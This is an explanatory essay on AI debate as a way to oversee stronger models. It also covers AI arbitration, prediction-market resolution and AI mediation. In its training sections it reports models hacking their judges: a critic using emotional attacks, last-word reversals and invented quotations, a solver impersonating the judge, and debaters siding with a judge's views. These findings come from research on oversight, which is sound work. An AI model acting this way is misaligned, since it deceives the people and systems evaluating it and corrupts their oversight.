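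The nudges in the proof have to be below about 0.04 percentage points, so Alice would need millions of steps to convey her message. The theorem also measures how much information the transcript contains, but a person reading it might not notice any of that information. So the proof shows that honest reports can serve a hidden purpose, but a debater would probably do this by choosing which true things to mention, as in the bridge example.

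A partial remedy lets Bob object to a persistent lean as well as to a single error. If Alice's reports lean the same way over a long run of steps, he can ask the judge to check the average. Checking the average over 10,000 steps can reveal a lean roughly a hundred times smaller than checking one step could. A debater who leans that much almost always loses, while an honest one still wins at least 60% of the time on the true claims that the theorem covers. The judge has to do more work, and the check catches only a persistent lean in the numbers, so it would miss a debater who reported every number correctly but talked mostly about maintenance.

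Barnes and Christiano had seen a cruder form of this problem in their human debates, where a debater would make several true claims that together suggested a false answer. They fixed it by letting the opponent challenge whether the claims together supported the answer. This works when the false impression is about the question under debate. In the bridge example it is about something else, so correcting it wouldn't change who wins, and Bob has nothing to gain by doing so.

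### What counts as a correct judgment?

All of this assumes that the judge can be right or wrong. People may answer the same question differently, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each human judgment as partly random. They define the correct answer as "yes" if a procedure that relies on these judgments would return "yes" more than two thirds of the time, and as "no" if it would return "yes" less than one third of the time.

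The simplest procedure is to ask one inspector whether a rusty beam deserves a rating of 4. If 80% of inspectors would say yes, then yes is the correct answer. If only 55% would, the question has no correct answer under the definition, so the theorems guarantee nothing about the debate. Asking more inspectors would only measure the split more precisely.

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem with ambiguously worded physics questions. They appointed a "question-definer", who could rule on what a question meant but did not see the debate. They also told judges to decide which answer was better rather than which was true. An outside ruling works well for a word like "deficient", because the parties mostly need some definition and can accept any sensible one.

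A varied jury works less well when jurors differ about what matters. If they split seven to four on whether a beam is cracked, at least four jurors are wrong. With the same split on whether a detour is worth the risk, perhaps nobody is wrong, and the choice of jurors may have determined the result. Irving's ε is then hard to interpret, because it counts errors and there is no agreed standard for what an error is.

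One possible standard is what people would conclude after very long and careful reflection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want debate to approximate those conclusions with less effort. Such reflection would correct the mistakes of a judge who overlooked a fact or fell for a trick. But if the engineer and the commissioner still valued a life differently after that, the correct outcome of the same debate would depend on which of them was the judge.

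## Do AI debates lead judges and trained models toward the truth?

The first experiment on AI debate used pictures of handwritten digits. In 2018 Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise a digit from six pixels picked at random, and it got 59.4% right. They then had two programs that could see the whole picture take turns picking the six pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With the classifier as judge, accuracy rose to 88.9%.

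Neither program could fake a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show. A debater who uses words can also make things up. Later experiments used questions in English, and their results have depended heavily on who judged and what the judge could see.

### Stories the judge has not read

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates between people over questions about the reading passages in QuALITY. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and the judges did not have full access to the passage. The judges did no better with the arguments than without them, whether each side argued once or twice.

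Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with longer debates and stronger debaters. They hired half of New York University's debate team, according to Michael (2024) in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Their judges had not read the story at all. For comparison, they introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. Judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and their confidence matched their accuracy better after debates.

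Zhang and colleagues note that many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote whatever the other side left out. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a person deciding whether to accept one AI system's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, so the comparison matters in practice.

Debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, but it did in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The study made AI debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of an argument and keeping the one that a judge model rated most convincing. Quanta Magazine reports that AI judges then reached the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% without a debate. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60% unaided.

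Later in 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton also tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic, with judges who could see the whole question. Debate still beat consultancy. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, it clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

Hiding the text from the judge favours debate because one quotation can settle the question. Suppose the question is who stole a necklace, and according to page 14 of the story, the butler was in Paris that night. The judge can rule out the butler once a debater quotes that sentence and software confirms that the quotation is genuine. The debaters have mainly searched the text for the judge. With a mathematics problem, the judge already has all the information and needs help with the reasoning, which a quotation can't supply. People who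 supervise much more capable AI systems will often need help with both.

The usual form of consultancy also makes debate look better by comparison, because the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would therefore be right half the time. If the consultant could choose its own answer and was right 80% of the time, the same judge would be right 80% of the time. This version, called open consultancy, is a fairer comparison.

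### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with open consultancy, without hiding any information from the judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. In the debates, a critic (the same model in a second role) then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judges' scores ranged from 0 to 1 and gave equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones.

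Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. For debate to work, the critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the criticism. For one of the pairs that did not benefit, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed from consultancies, which have no critic. With a critic, that fell to 16–31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

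Most of the benefit came from judges who stopped accepting wrong solutions. Adding a second consultant or further rounds of argument did not have the same effect. Once the judge had seen the first criticism, rebuttals changed almost nothing. In the holiday example of Irving and colleagues, each reply reversed the judge's opinion, but this happened in few of these debates.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an updated account, adds mathematics problems. Some of its scores show that the choice of comparison still matters:

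| Task | Debaters / judge | Debate | Open consultancy | Judge sees only the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |

In the first two rows, debate added something the judge could not get from the solution. In the third, the judge did just as well without any arguments as with debate, and debate beat consultancy only because the consultant's speeches made the judge perform worse.

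In the update, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall, a measure of how often it recognised the right verdict, of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" a critic who knows more. This is fine if the critic is trying to help, but a dishonest critic could exploit the judge's trust. A commenter objected that the set-up was an elaborate grader rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial, so their results show how useful an honest critic is.

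The debaters in all these experiments argued more or less freely, without the step-by-step rules that the theorems about debate require. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of debate. Results from free-form debate, whether good or disappointing, neither confirm nor refute the theorems.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

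A judge in a real dispute may have held a firm opinion for years, unlike someone judging a question about a story they haven't read. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had AI systems debate contested factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change before judges with mainstream or sceptical views. Debate improved the judges' accuracy more than consultancy did. It helped the mainstream judges most, but the sceptics also became more accurate, which is encouraging given older research on how people dismiss unwelcome evidence.

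*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, is a larger test on less familiar topics. The researchers recruited 507 people online, divided them among five conditions, and asked them about ten scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know well. About half of the participants began with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Someone who believes this is likely to accept the false claim that US policy in the 1970s supported only exploratory research into such aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the true claim and another for the false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words.

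Among the 92 people who each judged one debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 people) to 57.6% (53 people). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

The 16-point rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only two answers to choose from. If the debates had only confused people into guessing, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%. Better evidence comes from another condition, in which people read a debate and answered alone before discussing it in a group. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion, which guessing can't explain. That rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but together the two results suggest that the debates helped people somewhat.

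People who were confident after a debate were right more often. Keeping only judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 75% but discarded almost three quarters of them. A developer could use such a filter to collect fewer but more reliable judgments.

The study also tested juries. Under majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards. With more weight given to confident people, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. The researchers calculated both results by combining verdicts that individuals had already given in other conditions, so these are not independent confirmations. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterwards.

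AI judges benefited much less reliably. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A debate can add little to the accuracy of a judge that already gets 85% right, and can lower it considerably if the false side argues well.

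The researchers also told some AI judges to hold a true or a false belief. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it was given, so accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. This resembles the polarisation that psychologists have looked for in people. But a model told to play a sceptic may just be playing the part well, so the result is weak evidence about how a model would treat its own mistakes.

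Results from panels of AI judges supported the case for varied juries. In panels of three copies of the same model, a minority judge who was right gave up the correct answer in 25.8% of discussions, while one who was wrong switched to it in only 17.7%. In panels of different models, these figures were almost exactly reversed. Discussion also raised the accuracy of varied panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it did not improve the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of one model.

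### Helping the debaters agree

Debaters who cannot change sides will keep arguing even after one of them notices a mistake. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* lets them change their minds. Two AI consultants who disagree look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. In each of up to five rounds, each consultant keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and a weaker judge then gives a verdict.

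The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 57.0% after reading two consultants who had worked independently and 49.2% after debates.

In the collaborative version, the consultants nearly always agreed in the end, and the judge accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method therefore mostly measures how often the model with the right answer persuades the other. Always accepting the answer of the better model would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the procedure did, but a judge would have to know which model was better.

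Collaboration's advantage over debate also disappeared with stronger judges, who could apparently learn from watching two sides attack each other's arguments. The method assumes that the consultants are broadly honest, because if both wanted the judge to accept a false answer, they could agree on it in the first round. Collaboration therefore looks more useful for getting good answers from trustworthy models than for checking whether a model can be trusted.

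### Training models to satisfy a judge

The experiments since 2022 described so far all tested whether arguments help a judge. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, which raises the question of whether rewarding a model for winning debates improves the answers it gives without an opponent.

The danger is judge hacking, in which a model learns to get more answers accepted without getting more of them right. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this without debate by rewarding two small models when an AI judge accepted their solutions to school arithmetic problems. The judge saw each solution but not the answer key. In one case, the judge accepted 57% of a model's answers at the start of training and 91% at the end, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

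One problem asked how many pictures three children drew. The model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. Even the best judge in the experiment accepted the answer. With the same settings, training with an answer key did improve the larger of the two models by about five percentage points, so for that model the judge was the problem. Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but all of them accepted more as training went on.

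Adding an opponent might prevent this. In 2024 Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates about QuALITY passages and found that AI judges answered more accurately when they heard the trained debaters. Training consultants to persuade had no such effect. But the experimenters told each debater which answer to defend, so the training could improve its arguments without making it better at choosing an answer.

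Two teams removed that restriction in 2026. In both experiments, a single model learned to play two roles. As Alice, it wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, and as Bob, it criticised that solution. A weaker AI judge then decided whether the solution was correct. Alice was rewarded if the judge accepted the solution, and Bob if the judge rejected it.

Lennie Wells and colleagues found that Alice's answers became more accurate, but that Bob learned to exploit the judge, who increasingly rejected correct solutions. Bob attacked every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it contained a mistake. In one run, he first told the judge that Alice's solution seemed correct, then denounced it in the last speech, when she could no longer reply.

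Alice could still learn from such a judge if it accepted her correct solutions more often than her wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Most of her correct work goes unrewarded, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. If Bob became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, Alice would have nothing to learn from.

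Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind got a more favourable result in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's rewards come from an AI judge. The team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They used an answer key to measure progress, but trained on it only in a separate comparison.

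| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after hearing Bob | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

Adding Bob therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, or two percentage points. The difference he made after accuracy peaked matters more, because a developer who has no answer key can't see the peak and so can't know when to stop training. When Alice had only the judge to satisfy, her accuracy fell as training continued, although her rewards kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its highest level.

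Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By the time training was 30% complete, she did this in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, she did not learn these tricks, though she still skipped steps and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

The researchers at first told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but his rewards depended on the judge rejecting them, and by late in training he rarely conceded. He found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but also raised minor objections to the wording of the problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations. Letting Alice reply to him helped this weaker judge considerably, and brought her accuracy close to what it had been with the stronger judge and no replies.

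In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a lawyer who has to argue one side whatever the facts. They don't mind if he lies, because the developer will eventually keep only Alice's first answer. This is reasonable as long as Bob's lies damage her wrong answers more than her right ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton admit that his capital letters and talk of "catastrophic" errors do not inspire confidence.

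### Why the two training results differ

The results of the two experiments are more similar than they seem. In both, Alice became more accurate and Bob tried to manipulate the judge, but Bob succeeded far more often in the experiment by Wells and colleagues.

One likely reason is that their problems were too easy for their models. Kenton and colleagues point out that Alice could already solve most of them before training, and the stronger of the two judges could recognise most correct solutions. When most of Alice's solutions are correct, Bob has few real mistakes to find, so he can win often only by making correct solutions look wrong. Kenton and colleagues think this is also why Wells and colleagues limited how long the models could reason, which left Alice room to improve. The Gemini model had harder problems and made more mistakes, so honest criticism was rewarded more often.

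Another reason is that Kenton and colleagues limited Bob's criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. These runs are good evidence that the limit mattered, because they used the same kind of game. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably produces judge hacking by default. However, Bob may be unable to explain a subtle mistake in 150 words, so the judge may miss some errors that a longer criticism would expose.

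The two teams also used different models, problems and methods of training, so nobody can tell from comparing them how much each difference contributed.

It is also unclear whether Bob, the critic, needs any training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this with a substitute for training that takes less compute, in which a model writes 50 solutions to a problem and 50 criticisms of each, and the researchers select the ones that do best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked most lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this drop, but selecting the most damaging criticisms brought no clear further gain. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary tests that a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic.

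Part of the explanation may be that selection can only pick from what a model already writes, while training can teach Alice a trick she would almost never have tried, such as impersonating the judge. An untrained Bob may have no answer to it. Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions in its main experiments and calls its results on this point inconclusive.

### Questions with no answer key

Researchers test debate on mathematics, programming and puzzles because they can check the answers. Without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues could have watched Alice's rewards rise and concluded that training was going well. With these tasks, researchers can measure whether a judge's verdicts match the correct answers, how quickly a model learns to fool the judge, and whether an opponent slows this down. A method that fails on such tasks is unlikely to work on harder ones.

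But a developer who has an answer key doesn't need a debate, because training on the key works better. Debate is meant for tasks like assessing a research proposal or summarising a long investigation, and success in mathematics may not carry over to them. A judge can catch a wrong calculation by redoing it, but a research proposal with a bad assumption may read as well as a good one, and a confident attack on a good proposal may be hard to tell from a justified criticism.

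Tests on mathematics problems may also understate what debate can do. Kenton and colleagues asked the judge whether Alice's final answer was correct, not whether her reasoning was. If Bob showed that her fourth step was wrong, the judge still could not confidently reject the answer, since Alice might have reached the right number through faulty reasoning. The judge then had to solve the problem, which debate should make unnecessary. By contrast, a single confirmed flaw might be enough to reject a research proposal.

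Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such tasks by using small models as debaters and judge, and a much stronger model's answers in place of an answer key. This would detect tricks that fool the small judge but not the stronger model. However, models that learned from similar data may well share weaknesses, and the test would miss tricks that fool both. Another approach is to use questions that specialists can answer and the judges can't, such as whether an engineer's diagnosis of a cracked beam is right, and compare the judges' verdicts with the specialists'.

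Neither approach helps when the specialists disagree because they want different things. In 2025, María Victoria Carro and colleagues held debates on subjective questions, so they could not count correct verdicts. They first recorded each AI debater's opinion, then described to it a judge who held the opposite one. The debaters tended to choose the side the judge would like. They were more persuasive when they defended their own opinions, but in direct comparisons, arguments against those opinions were rated higher in quality. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had an advantage.

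An experiment of this kind can reveal faults that don't depend on the right answer, such as a debater flattering the judge or the order of speaking changing the verdict, but it can't show that a verdict is correct. If two AI systems debated how much inconvenience is worth accepting to avoid a small risk of death, and the commissioner changed sides, the researchers could record that the debate had been persuasive. Without an answer key, they couldn't tell whether it had improved the commissioner's judgment.

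## What happens when machines arbitrate or mediate real disputes?

Real disputes seldom have a known correct answer either, but people still have to end them. A procedure may end a dispute with the wrong decision, or with a correct one that the loser never accepts. A football referee who wrongly disallows a goal ends the argument on the pitch but may start a longer one among the fans. AI systems and related systems now decide or mediate disputes outside the laboratory, and so far they have a better record of ending disputes than of deciding them correctly or getting the losers to accept the result.

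### An AI arbitrator for construction cases

Suppose a roofer bills a homeowner $40,000, but the homeowner pays only $25,000 because the new roof leaks. They could go to court or to a private arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit founded in 1926, is the largest private provider of arbitration. In *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the association announced on 3 November that parties could now use an AI arbitrator in two-party construction disputes if both sides were content to have the case decided from documents, without a hearing.

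The developers had trained the system on more than 1,500 of the association's past construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). Both sides have to agree to use it. The product page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, describes what happens next:

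1. The roofer and the homeowner upload their arguments, evidence and legal sources. The AI summarises each submission, and the party who made it confirms or corrects the summary.
2. The AI writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the main issues. Both parties can comment on it.
3. The AI analyses each issue for a human arbitrator, who can give feedback on the analysis.
4. The AI drafts an award. The human arbitrator revises it as needed, signs it and issues it.

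The homeowner can add the leak back if the AI's summary leaves it out, but the parties never see the analysis in the third step or the draft in the fourth. If the AI reasons badly about who should pay for the leak, only the human arbitrator can notice before the award is final.

The human therefore makes the final decision, but nobody outside the association can tell how often it differs from the AI's. The product page advertises savings of time and money and "100% Human Judgment", but doesn't give that rate. The law firm Travers Smith suggested that parties would want to know whether the human had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. An arbitrator who reads a fluent draft before forming an opinion may just approve it, as judges in some debate experiments accepted whatever a better-informed critic told them.

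Even a high rate of agreement would be hard to interpret. The AI learned from human arbitrators' past decisions, so agreement can show at most that it decides as they do. If arbitrators had habitually given homeowners too little for leaks, the AI would have learned to do the same, and a human arbitrator with the same habit would sign the award.

### Few cases and firm awards

The arbitrator had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both parties have to consent, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Simson's *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (2026), published that month, described lawyers who were excited by the idea but reluctant to go first. The association has since opened the system to commercial disputes, still with two parties and documents only, but its product page doesn't list how many cases the system has handled.

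The claims about speed need some care for the same reason. In February 2026 the association was saying that the AI could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). That saving of 40–50% must have been a forecast, since there were no awards yet. The product page now cites "early results" that are 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper. These figures are more modest and more believable, but they are hard to assess without the number of cases behind them.

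The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for July 2026 show more of how such a system can go wrong. In some cases, a page could state that the claimant had submitted no position statement when there was one. The developers had also just fixed a fault that let the system work on the award before it had finished analysing the issues. Until that release, a new case defaulted to a binding award, so a homeowner who clicked through the form might have given up the right to go to court without meaning to. Users now have to choose between a binding and a non-binding award.

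The choice matters because American courts rarely undo an arbitrator's award. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, they can overturn one if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, behaved improperly or was biased, but they generally can't examine the reasoning, according to David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government. Horton doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award. So the law deliberately puts ending a dispute ahead of ending it correctly, and people choose arbitration partly because they want the dispute to be over.

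It is not yet settled how much of a decision an arbitrator may leave to a machine. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man accused a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case. A federal court in California dismissed his petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without addressing the question. A Canadian court, however, set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious error, such as a made-up case. In January 2026 California's Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and the association doesn't offer binding AI arbitration in that state.

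### A $242 million question about a jacket

An arbitrator can ask the parties what they meant, but a prediction market has to be settled from its written terms alone. On Polymarket, the largest blockchain-based prediction market, people buy shares that pay $1 each if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. On 22 May 2025 it opened a market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, would be photographed or filmed wearing a suit by 30 June. The answer would be determined by "a consensus of credible reporting".

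Zelensky had worn military-style clothes since the Russian invasion of 2022. At the NATO summit in late June, he wore a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt, according to 404 Media. Several news organisations called this a suit, but traders who had bet on "no" pointed out that it was an unusual one.

Polymarket sends such quarrels to UMA, an "oracle", which is a service that supplies facts about the outside world to programs on a blockchain. As on Arbitrum, an answer backed by a deposit stands unless someone else puts down a deposit to challenge it. If the challenges continue, people who hold UMA's digital tokens vote, and each vote counts in proportion to the tokens the voter has committed. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results:

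| Dispute | Leading answer | Share of votes | Share for "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | No suit yet | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| 30 June | No suit yet | 93.76% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | No suit | 93.25% | 5.44% |

The market closed on 8 July with the answer "no", after $242 million of trading. The money changed hands, so the procedure ended the dispute.

It is much less clear that the vote ended the dispute correctly, or that there was a correct answer. Hart argued that every general word has borderline cases, and a tailored jacket worn without a tie is a borderline case of "suit". The rule referred to press reports to avoid this problem, but the voters then had to decide which reports were credible and how many made a consensus. Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* complained that the voters were holding out against the BBC, among others.

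The 93% majority is weaker evidence than it looks because of how UMA pays its voters. Those who vote with the majority earn a reward, and those who vote against it lose some of their tokens. The idea is that people who can't coordinate will each vote for the truth because they expect the others to. But someone who thinks Zelensky wore a suit, and also thinks most people will vote "no", does better by voting "no". Bankless notes that an identical market in May had resolved to "no" although Zelensky had worn a similar outfit then. That result gave voters an obvious clue about how others would vote. One can defend the outcome as respect for precedent, which courts also value, but then the size of the majority shows only that the voters knew the precedent.

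The losers did not accept the result. One of them, quoted in The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, called it "the biggest scam in Polymarket history" and accused large token holders of manipulating the vote. Whether or not that charge is true, the system has a weakness, because a voter may also have money on the outcome. Tim Craig of the news site DL News quotes a defence of the voters, which holds that they have a strong incentive to follow the rules for the sake of the system's long-run health. That incentive is real, but a voter with a large enough bet could have a stronger one. Craig also describes a $7 million market in March 2025 on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States, which resolved to "yes" although the two countries had no official agreement. That vote seems to have gone against fairly clear wording.

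Some people have since proposed using AI to settle these markets. UMA's developers have experimented with a bot that suggests answers, while leaving disputes to the token holders. Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, would go further and have each market specify a language model and fixed instructions when it opens. The model would have no money at stake, and traders could show it pictures of the May outfit before betting to see whether it would classify the outfit as a suit. This would remove much of the surprise, but the model's answer could still be wrong, and with $242 million at stake, somebody would have a reason to plant articles to influence it.

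### The Habermas Machine

A mediator leaves the decision to the parties, so it doesn't have to determine who is right. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a large test of an AI mediator in *Science*. They called the mediator the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by reasoning together freely and as equals.

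The machine works with a small group, typically five people, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member writes down an opinion in private. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a statement. The members criticise it and the machine redrafts it in response. The members then make the final choice by voting on the results, and no one has to agree.

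The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. When participants compared the machine's statements with a human mediator's, they preferred the machine's 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, which the team compared to four people in 100 changing sides on an evenly split question. The team found similar effects in an online citizens' assembly chosen to resemble the British population.

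These are solid results, but smaller than the machine's name suggests. Participants with no preference would have chosen the machine's statement 50% of the time, and the competing statement in each group came from a randomly chosen participant, not a professional. A trained mediator can do things the machine doesn't, such as asking what a person is afraid of or checking a doubtful fact. If all five members believe that the bridge was inspected last month, and it wasn't, the machine may include the mistake in the statement they all endorse.

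Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, worried that the people most affected by the statement might belong to groups too small to influence it. The *Science* paper partly addresses this, since its analysis of the wording found that successful statements included dissenters' points while still reflecting the majority. But that only helps dissenters who take part in the discussion. If one household in a thousand depends on the bridge to reach a dialysis clinic, most groups of five won't include anyone from such a household.

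Garson also objected that the machine gives people no chance to explain their feelings and so develop some sympathy for the other side. The members write to the machine, not to one another. Habermas thought that agreement had authority because people had persuaded each other with reasons. A statement that a computer picked because everybody would probably like it might not have the same authority, even if the wording were identical.

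A rise in endorsement doesn't show that the groups reached a compromise, because people may also endorse a statement because it is vague. Suppose the machine offers the engineer and the commissioner the sentence "The county should keep people safe without causing needless delay." Both would sign it, and the county still wouldn't know whether to close the bridge. The participants also had nothing at stake when they gave way about the voting age in an online study, whereas the roofer would be giving up $15,000.

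In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues present AI mediation as a way to ease the old trade-off between having a thoughtful discussion, giving everyone an equal say and including a great many people. Software can help include more people by running thousands of small groups at once. Tessler and colleagues concede that much theoretical and practical work remains.

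### Would a panel of AI judges do better?

Courts often use several judges for hard cases, and AI models are easy to copy. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 gives a mathematical argument for using more judges, whether human or AI. Suppose an odd number of jurors vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and adding enough jurors brings its chance of being right as close to certainty as we like. But if p is below one half, as it could be when a skilled debater misleads the jurors, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

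With three jurors, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.7, this is 0.343 + 0.441, or 78.4%. With five jurors it is 83.7%.

The theorem depends heavily on independence. Suppose all five jurors think alike in a fraction r of cases and cast the same vote, which is right 70% of the time, and vote independently in the rest. The correlation between any two jurors' errors is then r.

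| Correlation between errors | Chance that a majority of five is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% |
| 0.7 | 74.1% |
| 0.95 | 70.7% |

At 0.95, the four extra jurors add less than one percentage point.

Real AI jurors are about this bad. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had language models decide which of two answers was better and measured how strongly errors were correlated across several votes from the same model. On a benchmark of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for models from MiniMax, another Chinese company. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% in a jury of three and 48.2% in a jury of five, differences small enough to be due to chance. Since that model did worse than a coin toss, Condorcet's theorem implies that five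 independent jurors with its accuracy would have been right only 43% of the time. The actual jurors avoided this drop because they mostly made the same errors.

Juries that mixed models from different families were still not independent, and they did worse than the theorem predicts for independent jurors with the same individual accuracy. Part of the reason may be that Yang and colleagues gave every juror the same instructions. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text. A mixed panel can still be better than a panel of copies, as some of the experiments with AI judges of debates suggest, but five AI judges from five companies would give an arbitration service fewer than five independent opinions.

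Yang and colleagues also swapped the order of the two answers and found that even the newest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its verdicts. If the roofer always files before the homeowner, an arbitrator with this bias would repeatedly favour one side. This particular fault is easy to remedy by running each case in both orders and sending any with conflicting verdicts to a person.

The same arithmetic applies when a human reviews an AI's draft. Two opinions are worth more than one to the extent that their errors are independent. The AI arbitrator's design reduces that independence because the human sees the machine's analysis before deciding. An arbitrator would be a better check if they wrote down a provisional decision from the parties' documents before opening the draft, though this would use up some of the time the system is meant to save.

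### Getting the loser to accept

Agreeing to a procedure in advance makes the result binding, but it doesn't make the result seem fair to people who lose money. Many of the people who bet on whether Zelensky would wear a suit felt cheated, even though they had all agreed to the procedure for settling the bet.

The American psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and the courts. He found that how fairly they thought officials had treated them mattered more than whether they had got what they wanted. They cared about having a chance to tell their side to someone neutral who took it seriously.

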